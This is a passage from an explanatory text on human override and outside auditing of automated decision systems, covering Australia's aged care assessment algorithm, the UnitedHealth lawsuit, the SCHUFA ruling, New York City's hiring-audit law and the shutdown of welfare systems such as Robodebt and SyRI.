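Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, explains that early guidance promised assessors they could override the algorithm, but the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing removed that option before launch. Since November 1, 2025, assessors have had to accept the algorithm's result for any continuing home support. They can depart from it only to recommend a different kind of care, such as end-of-life care or a nursing home. In talking points included in the department's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), officials say the rule is meant to give people with similar needs the same funding, and that the law doesn't allow a different level.

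Consistency is a serious reason to limit overrides. The insurance underwriters described earlier differed by 55% on the same case, and care shouldn't depend on which assessor visits. Money is also limited. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help on June 30, 2026, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, so generous overrides for some could mean longer waits for others. But consistent results are fair only if the formula is good, because a formula that underestimates dementia does so for everyone who has it.

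The department has little evidence that the formula is good. Officials cite 22,002 trial assessments from 2023. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed those data for the department, mainly to see whether they could support a classification system that ran alongside funding assessments without determining them. It said it would be prudent to run such a system for a period without affecting anyone's funding. It was not asked whether the system could operate without a human decision-maker. Experts had also estimated how much support people needed, but there is no public evidence that anyone checked these estimates against how people fared with that support.

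Assessors' answers determine the result, and the department cites this when people complain. Responding to a Guardian story, its spokesperson said that the algorithm "relies on assessors documenting their advice" first, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. Monique Ryan, an independent MP, replied that the output could be entirely wrong even if the answers were right. The department is shifting blame in the way Green describes, which is harder to defend here because the assessors cannot correct the output. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) says that responsibility stays with the institutions that design and run such systems.

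People have 28 days to ask the department to reconsider a decision. Liao reports 989 requests since the tool became mandatory, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. Many were withdrawn or had no legal standing, but by early June the department had upheld 92 decisions and changed 132, or 59% of those it ruled on. This suggests that the first decision was often wrong in these cases, but 59% isn't the tool's error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to ask.

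From June 29, 2026, the officials who approve assessments can send them back for correction, and the algorithm then calculates a new result. The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports that Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, called this "not really a fix" on LinkedIn. The change will help when an assessor has left something out. But it also gives assessors who disagree with a result a reason to adjust the answers until the algorithm gives the level they think is right, which would spoil the data the department uses to improve the formula.

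### The Ombudsman's report

On October 26, 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, whose office investigates complaints about the federal government, published a report on the tool. The office had already examined automatic cancellations of welfare payments, which are covered in the International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation* (2025). Anderson found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. He recommended a law letting the officials who approve assessments substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the department "noted" this recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases.

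The Ombudsman also said the trials and consultations the department cited had involved earlier versions of the tool. The department had not checked that all assessors had the clinical qualifications they needed, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. The department had published information about the funding algorithm on October 6, but it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use this to reproduce a result.

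The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically right or count how often they were wrong. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) recounts one family's complaint that their mother, who has a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten or eleven months despite considerable needs. Such cases justify an investigation, but they can't show how common the problem is. An independent review should report in the first half of 2027.

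Without those figures, nobody can say how much an override would improve decisions overall. An override is still more promising here than in most of Green's examples, because the assessor has interviewed the person and can know things the form doesn't record. The government hasn't agreed to allow one. A bill to restore the override passed the Senate in 2026, but Aged Care Insite reports that the government moved to shut down debate on it. In November a Senate committee recommended changing the law immediately. The government instead expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to start in January 2027.

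### The UnitedHealth lawsuit

In Australia, everyone agrees that the assessor can't change the result. It is harder to tell what is happening when a reviewer can disagree with the system but an employer discourages it. Families allege this about UnitedHealth, America's largest health insurer.

A subsidiary of UnitedHealth used a model called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need to stay in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. Two families sued in November 2023, claiming that the company cut off payment based on these estimates and overruled patients' doctors. One patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. His family paid for about a year of care after the insurer stopped paying. The news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%, which would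 let staff depart from a 20-day prediction by less than five hours.

UnitedHealth denies that the model makes coverage decisions. It says the estimates help staff and families plan care, and that doctors decide coverage according to Medicare's rules. Those rules let an insurer consult a prediction, but the insurer must also consider the patient's condition before ending their care.

The families claim that the model is wrong 90% of the time, because patients who appeal win about nine times in ten. They also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At that rate, 1,000 refusals would lead to two appeals, and we can infer very little from them about the other 998. The low appeal rate is itself a problem, because a company can make many wrong refusals before appeals become expensive. The figures for private Medicare plans as a whole are less extreme. In 2023, patients appealed 12% of refusals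 of advance approval and at least partly won 82% of those appeals, according to the health research organisation KFF.

In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims but let the families pursue those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The contract claim survived because UnitedHealth had said in its policy documents that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The two sides were still exchanging evidence in early 2026. The ruling did not settle how staff used the model, and the internal targets and messages that could show this are not normally public.

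### When a score counts as the decision

The same question arose under European law in a case about loans. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific laws, but even then people must usually be able to get a human to intervene and to contest the result.

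SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay and sells the score to lenders. A woman who was refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. It gave her the score and a general explanation but kept the weights secret. It argued that Article 22 of the GDPR didn't apply to it because the lender had made the decision.

The European Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023, ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The Court reasoned that if only the lender's final step counted as a decision, people would lose their protection, because the lender usually can't explain the score and the agency that can would have no duty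 to do so.

The ruling closes the loophole that Green identified in rules against "solely" automated decisions. If the score effectively settled the matter, Article 22 still applies to it even when a bank employee signs the refusal. However, the Court did not say what counts as "strongly". How often a lender departs from the score is useful evidence, but it isn't enough on its own, since a careful reviewer will usually agree with an accurate score. A regulator would also need to know what else the reviewer looked at and whether any of it could have changed the decision. In the UnitedHealth case, a 1% target would be much better evidence than a rate of agreement.

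### What review needs in order to work

Reviewers need time to read a file. In the fraud example, a caseworker who spends half an hour on each of the 1,140 flagged claims would need about 15 working weeks. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim its software had marked for refusal. No doctor could judge a claim in that time, though Cigna disputed the account.

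Reviewers also need information that the software lacks, and ideally they should form a view before seeing its answer. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of the advice when they were asked for a preliminary decision first. With Universal Credit advances, DWP goes further by hiding the score and mixing in random low-risk requests, so staff can't assume that a case is suspicious because it reached them. This should reduce automation bias. But staff can't correct a score they can't see, so someone else has to look for faults in the model.

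Reviewers need the authority to override the system and protection from punishment for using it. Australia's assessors lack the legal power to change a funding level. The families allege that UnitedHealth's staff could override the software but risked their jobs by doing so. Requiring written reasons for an override is reasonable, but it discourages overrides if reviewers can agree with the software without giving reasons. An agency could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of both overrides and agreements.

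Finally, reviewers need to find out when they were wrong, and a simple count of correct overrides can mislead. Of the 1,140 flagged claims, 160 are fraudulent. A caseworker who cleared 500 flagged claims at random would be right about 86% of the time, because most flagged people are honest, but would let through about 70 frauds. A skilled caseworker might clear 500 and let through only 20. To tell the two apart, the agency has to investigate some of the claims each has cleared. In a random sample of 100, it should find about 14 frauds from the first caseworker and about four from the skilled one.

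Australia could collect such evidence without changing the law. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing already monitors overrides to find assessors who depart from its guidance. It could also ask every assessor to record the funding level they would have chosen, then have independent clinicians examine a sample of the cases where the assessor and the algorithm disagreed, without knowing which answer came from the algorithm.

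## Whether outsiders can audit the system

Even a careful caseworker who reviews flagged claims one at a time could miss that a model flags foreign applicants too often, because that kind of fault only shows up across thousands of cases. An audit looks for such faults by examining how a system treats many people. Outside auditors have less reason than the developer or the agency to play down faults, but they usually have more trouble finding them.

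### Test cases, donated data and records

Outsiders can run the cheapest kind of audit without anyone's cooperation. They send the system invented cases that differ in one respect and compare the results. Bertrand and Mullainathan used this method to test employers, answering job advertisements with fictitious CVs. If only the names differ, the names must explain any consistent gap. In 2020 an American federal judge ruled that researchers who create fake profiles to test job sites for discrimination do not commit a computer crime, though a site can still close their accounts. The method can't show whether a system's predictions come true, because invented people have no later outcomes, such as repaying a loan or defaulting on it.

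People who have dealt with a system can also pool their results. In 2018 German campaigners asked the public to donate their credit reports from SCHUFA, and journalists at Der Spiegel and the broadcaster BR analysed more than 2,000 of them. They found people with poor scores whose reports contained nothing negative. Someone with a baffling score has more reason to donate a report, so such a collection can prove that a fault exists but not how common it is. Companies can also obstruct these projects. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension let volunteers share the political adverts they saw.

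An auditor with records can compare predictions with outcomes. In 2016 ProPublica used Florida's public records law to get the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one county, then checked who faced new charges within two years. Among those not charged again, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, against 23% of white defendants. The developer replied that people with the same score reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. Both findings can be true, for the same arithmetical reason as in the earlier example of two groups of college students.

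An auditor who has the model itself can find out why a score is high. Reporters with a copy of Rotterdam's model, a set of 500 decision trees, could enter any claimant's details and see which of them raised the score.

### Finding out that a system exists

Outsiders can't audit systems they don't know exist, so some governments publish registers of them. According to Computer Weekly, Britain's register had 125 entries in March 2026, up from 33 a year earlier, but the department in charge admitted to MPs that some expected entries were missing.

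Canada published its first federal register of AI systems in November 2025, listing 409 systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all of them. Only 42 of more than 200 federal bodies appear in the register. Almost a quarter of the entries don't specify what data the system uses, and few describe how uncertain the output is or how departments train staff to interpret it. The border agency's Fuzzy Search tool, which flags high-risk travellers and goods, draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system listed, but its entry contains almost nothing about how officers check a flag.

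The register has no entry under the name Chinook, the software that immigration officers have used since 2018 to condense visa applications into short summaries. The immigration department says Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel and is not AI. That may well be true, but an officer who relies on a summary can miss evidence in the full file whether or not AI produced the summary. A register of all software that influences decisions about people would be harder to avoid than one limited to AI.

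Canadian departments must also publish impact assessments for automated decisions. Das and colleagues cite a finding that the public could see government assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools. Even a published assessment may be of little use to the people it concerns. The immigration department released one, along with a peer review, for the system that sorts visitor visa applications by risk, but Das, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, found that applicants on Reddit still compared their cases to work out how officials decide.

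These registers rely on departments to report their own AI tools. So does New York City's list of its agencies' AI tools, which a state audit criticised in 2026, according to City & State (2026). Readers therefore can't tell whether an agency missing from a list has no tools to report or failed to report them. Private companies mostly don't have to report at all.

### Secrecy and black-box access

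Companies often refuse access on the grounds that their model is a trade secret, and benefit agencies also argue that publishing details would help fraudsters. The risk of fraud is a good reason not to publish exact weights and thresholds, but agencies can still share them with an auditor who is bound to confidentiality.

In February 2025 the European Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of their credit score had a right to an intelligible explanation of how the company that scored them used their data. If the company thinks this would reveal a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy. The ruling helps people understand their own scores, but it doesn't give auditors access to the many people's scores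 they need.

Even when companies admit auditors, they often grant only black-box access, which means auditors can see a system's outputs but not its workings, data or development records. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. The examples in the last column apply these categories to a fraud check.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Example in a fraud check |
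|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for chosen inputs | Change a claimant's nationality and see whether the flag changes |
| Grey-box | Some internal information | See how close each claim came to the threshold |
| White-box | The whole model | Trace which facts produced a score |
| Outside-the-box | Data, code, documents, internal tests | Check how caseworkers labelled the old claims |

One objection to black-box audits is that a system can have far too many possible combinations of inputs to test. Rotterdam's model used 315 inputs, and if each had been a yes or no, there would have been about 10⁹⁵ different claimants to try. The auditor has to guess which cases matter, and can miss a rare fault or mistake an oddity of the test for a property of the system.

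Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that a useful audit needs at least black-box access. Such access provides evidence about the actual system, which documents alone can't do, and an auditor can put thousands of questions to software more easily than to a human manager. The two papers are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient.

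Much of Casper and colleagues' case for white-box access concerns large AI models, which an auditor may need to retrain to uncover hidden abilities. For a benefits or hiring model, the accompanying records probably matter more. An auditor could query Amsterdam's fraud model repeatedly without learning that its target, "investigation-worthy", depended on caseworkers' opinions. Companies can provide deeper access without handing over the model by letting auditors run tests on company computers or work in a secure room, with legal penalties for leaks.

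### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Even with full access, an auditor faces the problem of selective labels, because some decisions prevent anyone from observing the outcomes needed to check them. Suppose a lender approves 800 of 1,000 applicants, and 40 of them default. Had the lender approved everyone, the default rate would have been 4% if all 200 rejected applicants repaid and 24% if none did. The lender's records are consistent with both, so they can't show whether any particular refusal was correct.

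Liu, Molinari and Velez point out that the documentation required by the EU's AI Act can have the same gap, but they show that an auditor can sometimes reach a firm conclusion despite it. For certain measures of accuracy and fairness, the auditor can compare the lender's model with an alternative under every possible pattern of missing outcomes. If the alternative is more accurate for both groups and no less fair under every pattern, the lender can't defend its model by pointing to the missing data.

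### Predictions that change their own evidence

Sometimes the outcomes are all on record, but the prediction helped cause them. A bank that considers a borrower risky charges more interest, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, set out the mathematics of such cases. Ordinary machine learning looks for the model with the smallest average error on a fixed set of data. Here the data depend on which model the bank uses. Let θ stand for the model's settings, *D*(θ) for the population of cases and outcomes that results from using it, and ℓ(*Z*; θ) for its error on a case *Z*. The performative risk is the model's average error on the world it helps create:

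PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θ)

A model θ\* is performatively stable if no other model would have a smaller error on the data that θ\* produces:

θ\* = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θ\*)

At a stable point, the bank can collect new data and retrain, and it will get the same model back.

Suppose that 16% of a certain group of borrowers default at the standard interest rate. The bank raises their rate in line with their risk score, and each ten points on the score add two points to the default rate:

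default rate = 16% + 0.2 × score

The bank trains its first model on loans at the standard rate, so the model gives this group a score of 16%. The bank raises the group's interest rate accordingly, and 19.2% default. It retrains the model on the new data, the score rises to 19.2%, and 19.84% default. The figures soon settle at 20%, the stable point, where the score and the default rate are equal.

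An auditor examines 1,000 of these borrowers. The model predicted 200 defaults and 200 occurred, so it looks perfectly calibrated. But only 160 of the borrowers would have defaulted at the standard interest rate. The higher rate caused the other 40 defaults, and the bank's current records don't distinguish them from the rest.

The stable model doesn't have the smallest error. If the bank gave everyone in the group a score of 10%, it would charge less interest and 18% would default. The Brier score, the average squared error, would be 0.154 instead of 0.160, because rarer events are easier to predict. An auditor who checked calibration would fail this model for predicting 10% when the true rate was 18%, although 20 fewer people in every 1,000 would default than under the stable model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows more generally that stable models can be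 far from the best available.

Deliberately understating the risk is a poor remedy because it would mislead anyone who reads the score. In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin propose that organisations predict what will happen under each decision they could make. In the example, the bank would report a default rate of 16% at standard interest and 20% at the higher rate, making it clear that the higher rate raises the risk of default. To check those two numbers, an auditor would need the bank to offer the standard rate to some borrowers chosen at random. About 1,450 borrowers at each rate would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

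Acting on a prediction can also make it false. Zezulka and Genin describe a model, based on a study from Pittsburgh, that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The rating was accurate because hospitals had been sending asthmatics straight to intensive care. If doctors had used the model to decide whom to treat at home, asthmatics would have lost the care that kept them alive. An audit on old records would have passed this model too, but someone would at least have noticed the deaths, whereas when a high-risk score makes itself true, the outcomes seem to confirm it.

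### Systems that change after the audit

A system can also behave differently when someone is testing it. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution while they ran. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. This came to light in 2015, after researchers measured the exhaust of cars as they were driven. In 2017 The New York Times revealed that Uber had been identifying city inspectors and showing them a false version of its app. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows an auditor's test cases can adjust a model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

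Even an honest company can make an audit out of date by retraining its model or moving a threshold. A regulator could check for this by running a random sample of last month's real cases through the version the auditor examined and comparing the results with the decisions the company made. The company would have to keep old versions of the system and a log of its decisions.

### New York City's hiring law

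New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the requirement, Local Law 144, since July 5, 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test the tool every year for differences by race and sex. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

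The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply with it, although other discrimination laws would apply.

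*Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Wright and colleagues couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The researchers call this "null compliance". The law covers a tool if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that weights a score at 40% and two interviews at 30% each is therefore covered, but one that weights all three equally is not, even if both use the same software.

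Employers with bad results also have a reason not to publish. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost more. This may be why nearly all the ratios Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later gathered 116 audits from 44 reports, all they could find up to November 2024. More than half contained at least one ratio below 0.8, but the bigger problem was that many of the figures meant little. One audit used a random number generator to produce applicants' scores. Others pooled data from several employers, so readers couldn't tell whether any of it came from the company that posted the audit. Some employers replaced last year's report with the new one at the same web address. Without version numbers, nobody could tell whether a change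 in the results came from a change in the software.

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a tool selected *s* of *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and *x* applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between two extremes:

*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

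If a tool selects 40 of 100 women and 50% of men, the impact ratio is 0.8. But suppose there are another 50 applicants whose sex is unknown. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the rate for women would be 40 / 150, or 27%, and the impact ratio would be 0.53. Among audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on this worst-case assumption. The figure was 28% when Gerchick and colleagues assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others.

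### Enforcement since the comptroller's report

The city did little to correct any of this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement of the law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department waited for complaints, yet 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. Its staff had found one problem in their review of 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same 32 companies.

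The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including handling complaints better and asking employers to demonstrate their tools. It also has more money and staff, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the FTC. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note from the law firm WilmerHale, tells businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general. Better enforcement would help with missing or careless audits, but the law would still lack a minimum standard.

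Since January 1, 2026, an Illinois employer violates civil rights law if its use of AI has a discriminatory effect, or if it fails to tell employees about the AI, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). New York only requires employers to measure discriminatory effects. But Illinois doesn't require a yearly audit, so a rejected applicant may have no figures to prove discrimination.

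### Audits that led to changes

Some audits with no legal force have achieved more. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software that classifies people in photographs as male or female, using 1,270 pictures of members of parliament. The software misclassified 21–35% of darker-skinned women and fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men. All three companies released new versions within seven months. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test, the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. They also tested two companies that the first audit had not named, and one of them, Amazon, misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women. This is good evidence that being named led the companies to improve, though two companies are a small comparison group.

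That audit needed only black-box access because the right answers were already known. Instacart's price tests were similarly easy to judge because anyone can see that two prices differ, whereas few people could understand a table of impact ratios as quickly. The company stopped the tests within weeks of the volunteers' findings.

Harder questions may need a regulator. In 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained that Apple's credit card, issued by Goldman Sachs, had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit. New York's financial regulator demanded the bank's records and analysed nearly 400,000 applications. In 2021 it reported finding no unlawful discrimination against women, though it criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. Public complaints alone could not have settled the question. An audit that clears a system is also valuable, provided the auditor had the power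 to uncover any wrongdoing.

### Researchers' access to platform data in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act gives independent researchers a legal right to some of the evidence that companies usually keep private. This right covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including large shops such as Amazon as well as social media.

Since October 29, 2025, researchers have been able to apply to a national regulator for a platform's non-public data, such as data on how it tests or ranks what its users see. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. Their research must concern a "systemic risk" in the EU, which can include harm to fundamental rights, elections or children. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes if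 it doesn't have the data or if sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must propose an alternative. The regulator has 80 working days to decide on an application, so the first requests were unlikely before 2026, and it is too early to judge the results.

Platforms must also give qualified researchers access to data that are already public, and some have resisted. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such research, and X challenged the fine in court. The Commission had also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made access too burdensome.

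Researchers still need a way to check the data they receive. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given to academics left out about half of its American users. An Italian researcher discovered this by comparing the dataset with figures Facebook had published elsewhere.

The law could plausibly cover a study of personalised prices on a very large shopping site. But it gives no access to the models used by lenders, employers, hospitals or benefit agencies, whose wrong predictions usually do more harm to the person concerned.

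### What an effective audit would need

The first step in overseeing a hiring tool is to place duties on the vendor as well as the employer. Wright and colleagues found that neither employers nor their auditors typically have access to the vendor's training data and inner workings. A city may be unable to regulate a vendor based elsewhere, but a state or national government could require each vendor to register its product, list its customers and keep every version of the product. A missing audit would then be evidence of a violation.

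The auditor should get the logged scores, the decisions that followed and whatever outcomes the organisation recorded, all broken down by group. For lending or fraud checks, at least in systems that affect many people, the regulator should also be able to require a small random sample of cases in which the model's prediction doesn't determine the decision. Without that sample, the auditor can't measure the errors that selective labels hide or the defaults that a high score causes.

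Who chooses and pays the auditor also matters. Gerchick and colleagues found one firm that marked tools as having "passed" its standards, but no published audit in which it had failed one. The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally hired their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported an experiment in 2013 in which some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors sometimes rechecked their readings. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and their factories went on to pollute less. Hiring software is harder to measure than pollution, but employers who pay for their own audits have the same reason to prefer a lenient auditor.

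Finally, a bad audit result has to have consequences. Legislators could set an impact ratio below which an employer must justify the tool or stop using it. They could also give the regulator power to demand records, order a repeat test, and suspend the tool if the employer misses a deadline. The fine for withholding an audit should be larger than the likely cost of publishing a bad one. In New York City it can be smaller, so an employer with a biased tool may be better off withholding the audit.

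## Whether a system can be switched off once people rely on it

An audit can give an organisation good reason to suspend a system, but by then its staff may have no other way to do the work. Two studies of how organisations stopped using such systems both describe cases that took years. However, the studies drew mostly on systems that had caused public controversy, which are probably harder to shut down than most.

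### Two studies of systems that stopped

Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled or paused. They asked experts for examples and searched news stories and government documents. About half the systems concerned policing and the courts, and 12 concerned welfare, mostly fraud detection. The researchers studied 12 of the 61 in depth, using documents and 23 interviews.

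Public bodies were already using 31 of the 61 systems when those systems ended. Nine more ended after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 cases were pre-emptive bans, many of them on police use of facial recognition. Excluding the bans, nearly three-quarters of the systems had affected real decisions before anyone stopped them.

Most of the systems were stopped for several reasons. Officials' doubts about whether the system worked played a part in 31 cases, criticism from campaigners in 26, press investigations in 24 and legal action in 19. Nine of those 19 were bans by city councils, and ten were legal challenges, eight of which had succeeded. The true success rate of legal challenges is probably lower, because Redden and colleagues searched only for systems that had stopped and so would have missed most lawsuits that failed.

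Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, partly avoided this problem by including campaigns that had not succeeded. They studied "algorithm abandonment", an organisation's decision to stop developing or using an algorithm because of its actual or possible harms. They built timelines for 40 campaigns from news reports, research and court documents. When they wrote, 24 had ended in abandonment. They chose campaigns with enough public material to study, so 24 out of 40 does not estimate how often campaigns succeed.

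They found six phases, which some campaigns skipped or repeated. In discovery, people learn that a system exists or does harm. Pittsburgh had been experimenting with predictive policing for more than a year before the public found out. In diagnosis, critics collect evidence. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers asked home-care nurses to fill in assessments for 1,200 patients, to see how a proposed formula would change the patients' care. In dissemination, critics publicise the findings, and the dialogue with the organisation that follows may begin with a denial. In the decision phase, the organisation chooses to repair the system, abandon it or carry on. In the last phase, death, the organisation winds the system down and people seek redress.

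Johnson and colleagues also identified seven factors that affect whether and how quickly a campaign succeeds. Campaigns against consumer products succeeded fastest because users could see the products go wrong, whereas people scored by an agency often don't know about the system. Campaigns also did better when the organisation gave public notice, outsiders could test the system, the press took an interest, and the system had a clearly stated purpose that critics could attack. It helped if legislators were willing to ban that kind of system, since a case under older law can take years. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement over home-care budgets.

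The seventh factor, how many other processes depend on the system, is the only one about dependence. The others affect whether people can find out about a system and put pressure on its owner. This may mean that persuading an organisation to stop using a system is usually harder than doing the work another way. But a study based on news reports and court files could easily underestimate dependence, because those sources record arguments better than engineering problems or costs.

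### From four days to several years

The table compares five well-known cases, most of them fixed-rule systems.

| System | Kind | Time to stop | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| England's exam grades | Statistical formula | Four days after results | Protests |
| SyRI, Netherlands | Secret risk model | Nearly two years after a lawsuit began | Privacy ruling |
| Arkansas home care | Fixed rules | About three years after launch | Court rulings |
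| Robodebt, Australia | Fixed rules | Nearly four years after launch | Lawsuits and campaigning |
| South Africa's relief grant | Fixed rules | Unresolved three years after a lawsuit began | High Court ruling, under appeal |

The pandemic forced England to cancel its exams in 2020, so teachers predicted each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject. The exam regulator's formula then converted most of these rankings into grades, based largely on each school's past results. A strong student at a school with weak past results could get an unfairly low grade. On August 13 students learned that the formula had lowered nearly 40% of teachers' A-level grades. They protested, and on August 17 the government restored the teachers' grades, letting students keep the formula's grade if it was higher. The government could act quickly because the teachers' grades were already on file. All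 the students had also received their results on the same morning, so the scale of the problem was obvious.

Few of the people whose records went through SyRI could have organised a protest like that. Dutch agencies used the system to combine records on taxes, benefits, housing and debts and flag people who might be committing fraud. They did not tell those people, and the government kept the model secret. Civil rights groups sued in 2018. In February 2020 a court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked. The ruling still allowed other ways of linking data, and in 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a broader data-sharing law that critics had nicknamed "Super SyRI".

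Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgement to decide how many hours of home care disabled people needed. A formula then used the answers to a questionnaire to place each person in one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. It cut the care of Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32. No one in the state could explain such cuts, according to Johnson and colleagues. Legal aid lawyers eventually established that the software had mishandled some conditions, including cerebral palsy. A state court struck down the formula in 2018 because officials had not given the public proper notice of the change.

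Robodebt compared people's annual income, as recorded by the tax office, with the income they had reported each fortnight while claiming benefits. If it had no fortnightly pay records, the software spread the annual figure evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and truthfully reported no income while claiming benefits for the other half. The software would average this to A$1,000 a fortnight and calculate that the person had failed to report that amount in every fortnight on benefits. The claimant then had to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years before. Redden and colleagues note that the scheme continued for nearly four years despite critical reviews and press coverage. The government stopped using the method in November 2019, shortly before conceding a court case, and later agreed to refund about A$720 million.

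South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to people with little or no income. Under rules made in 2022, people could apply only online, and software checked their bank accounts and government databases. A loan or money received for somebody else could count as income, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022.

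In January 2025 the High Court found these rules unconstitutional and ordered the government to accept applications in person. The government appealed, and in South Africa an appeal normally suspends the original order. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on August 25, 2026 (Roberts, 2026). GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that the judges reserved their decision.

### When Australia changed the law but not the software

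Four years after Robodebt ended, Australian officials learned that another automated welfare system might be breaking the law. Like Robodebt, the Targeted Compliance Framework applies fixed rules. Since 2018 it has given demerits to people on unemployment benefits who miss appointments or apply for too few jobs. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, and a separate agency, Services Australia, pays the benefits. People with five demerits enter a "penalty zone" unless an assessment finds that they can't meet the requirements. The first failure in that zone costs a week's benefit, the second costs two weeks', and the third leads to cancellation, which means at least four weeks without payment.

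Under the original law, officials had to impose the penalty if the person had no reasonable excuse. On April 8, 2022, Parliament changed "must" to "may", so officials also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate, for instance when someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon. But nobody changed the software, which still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse.

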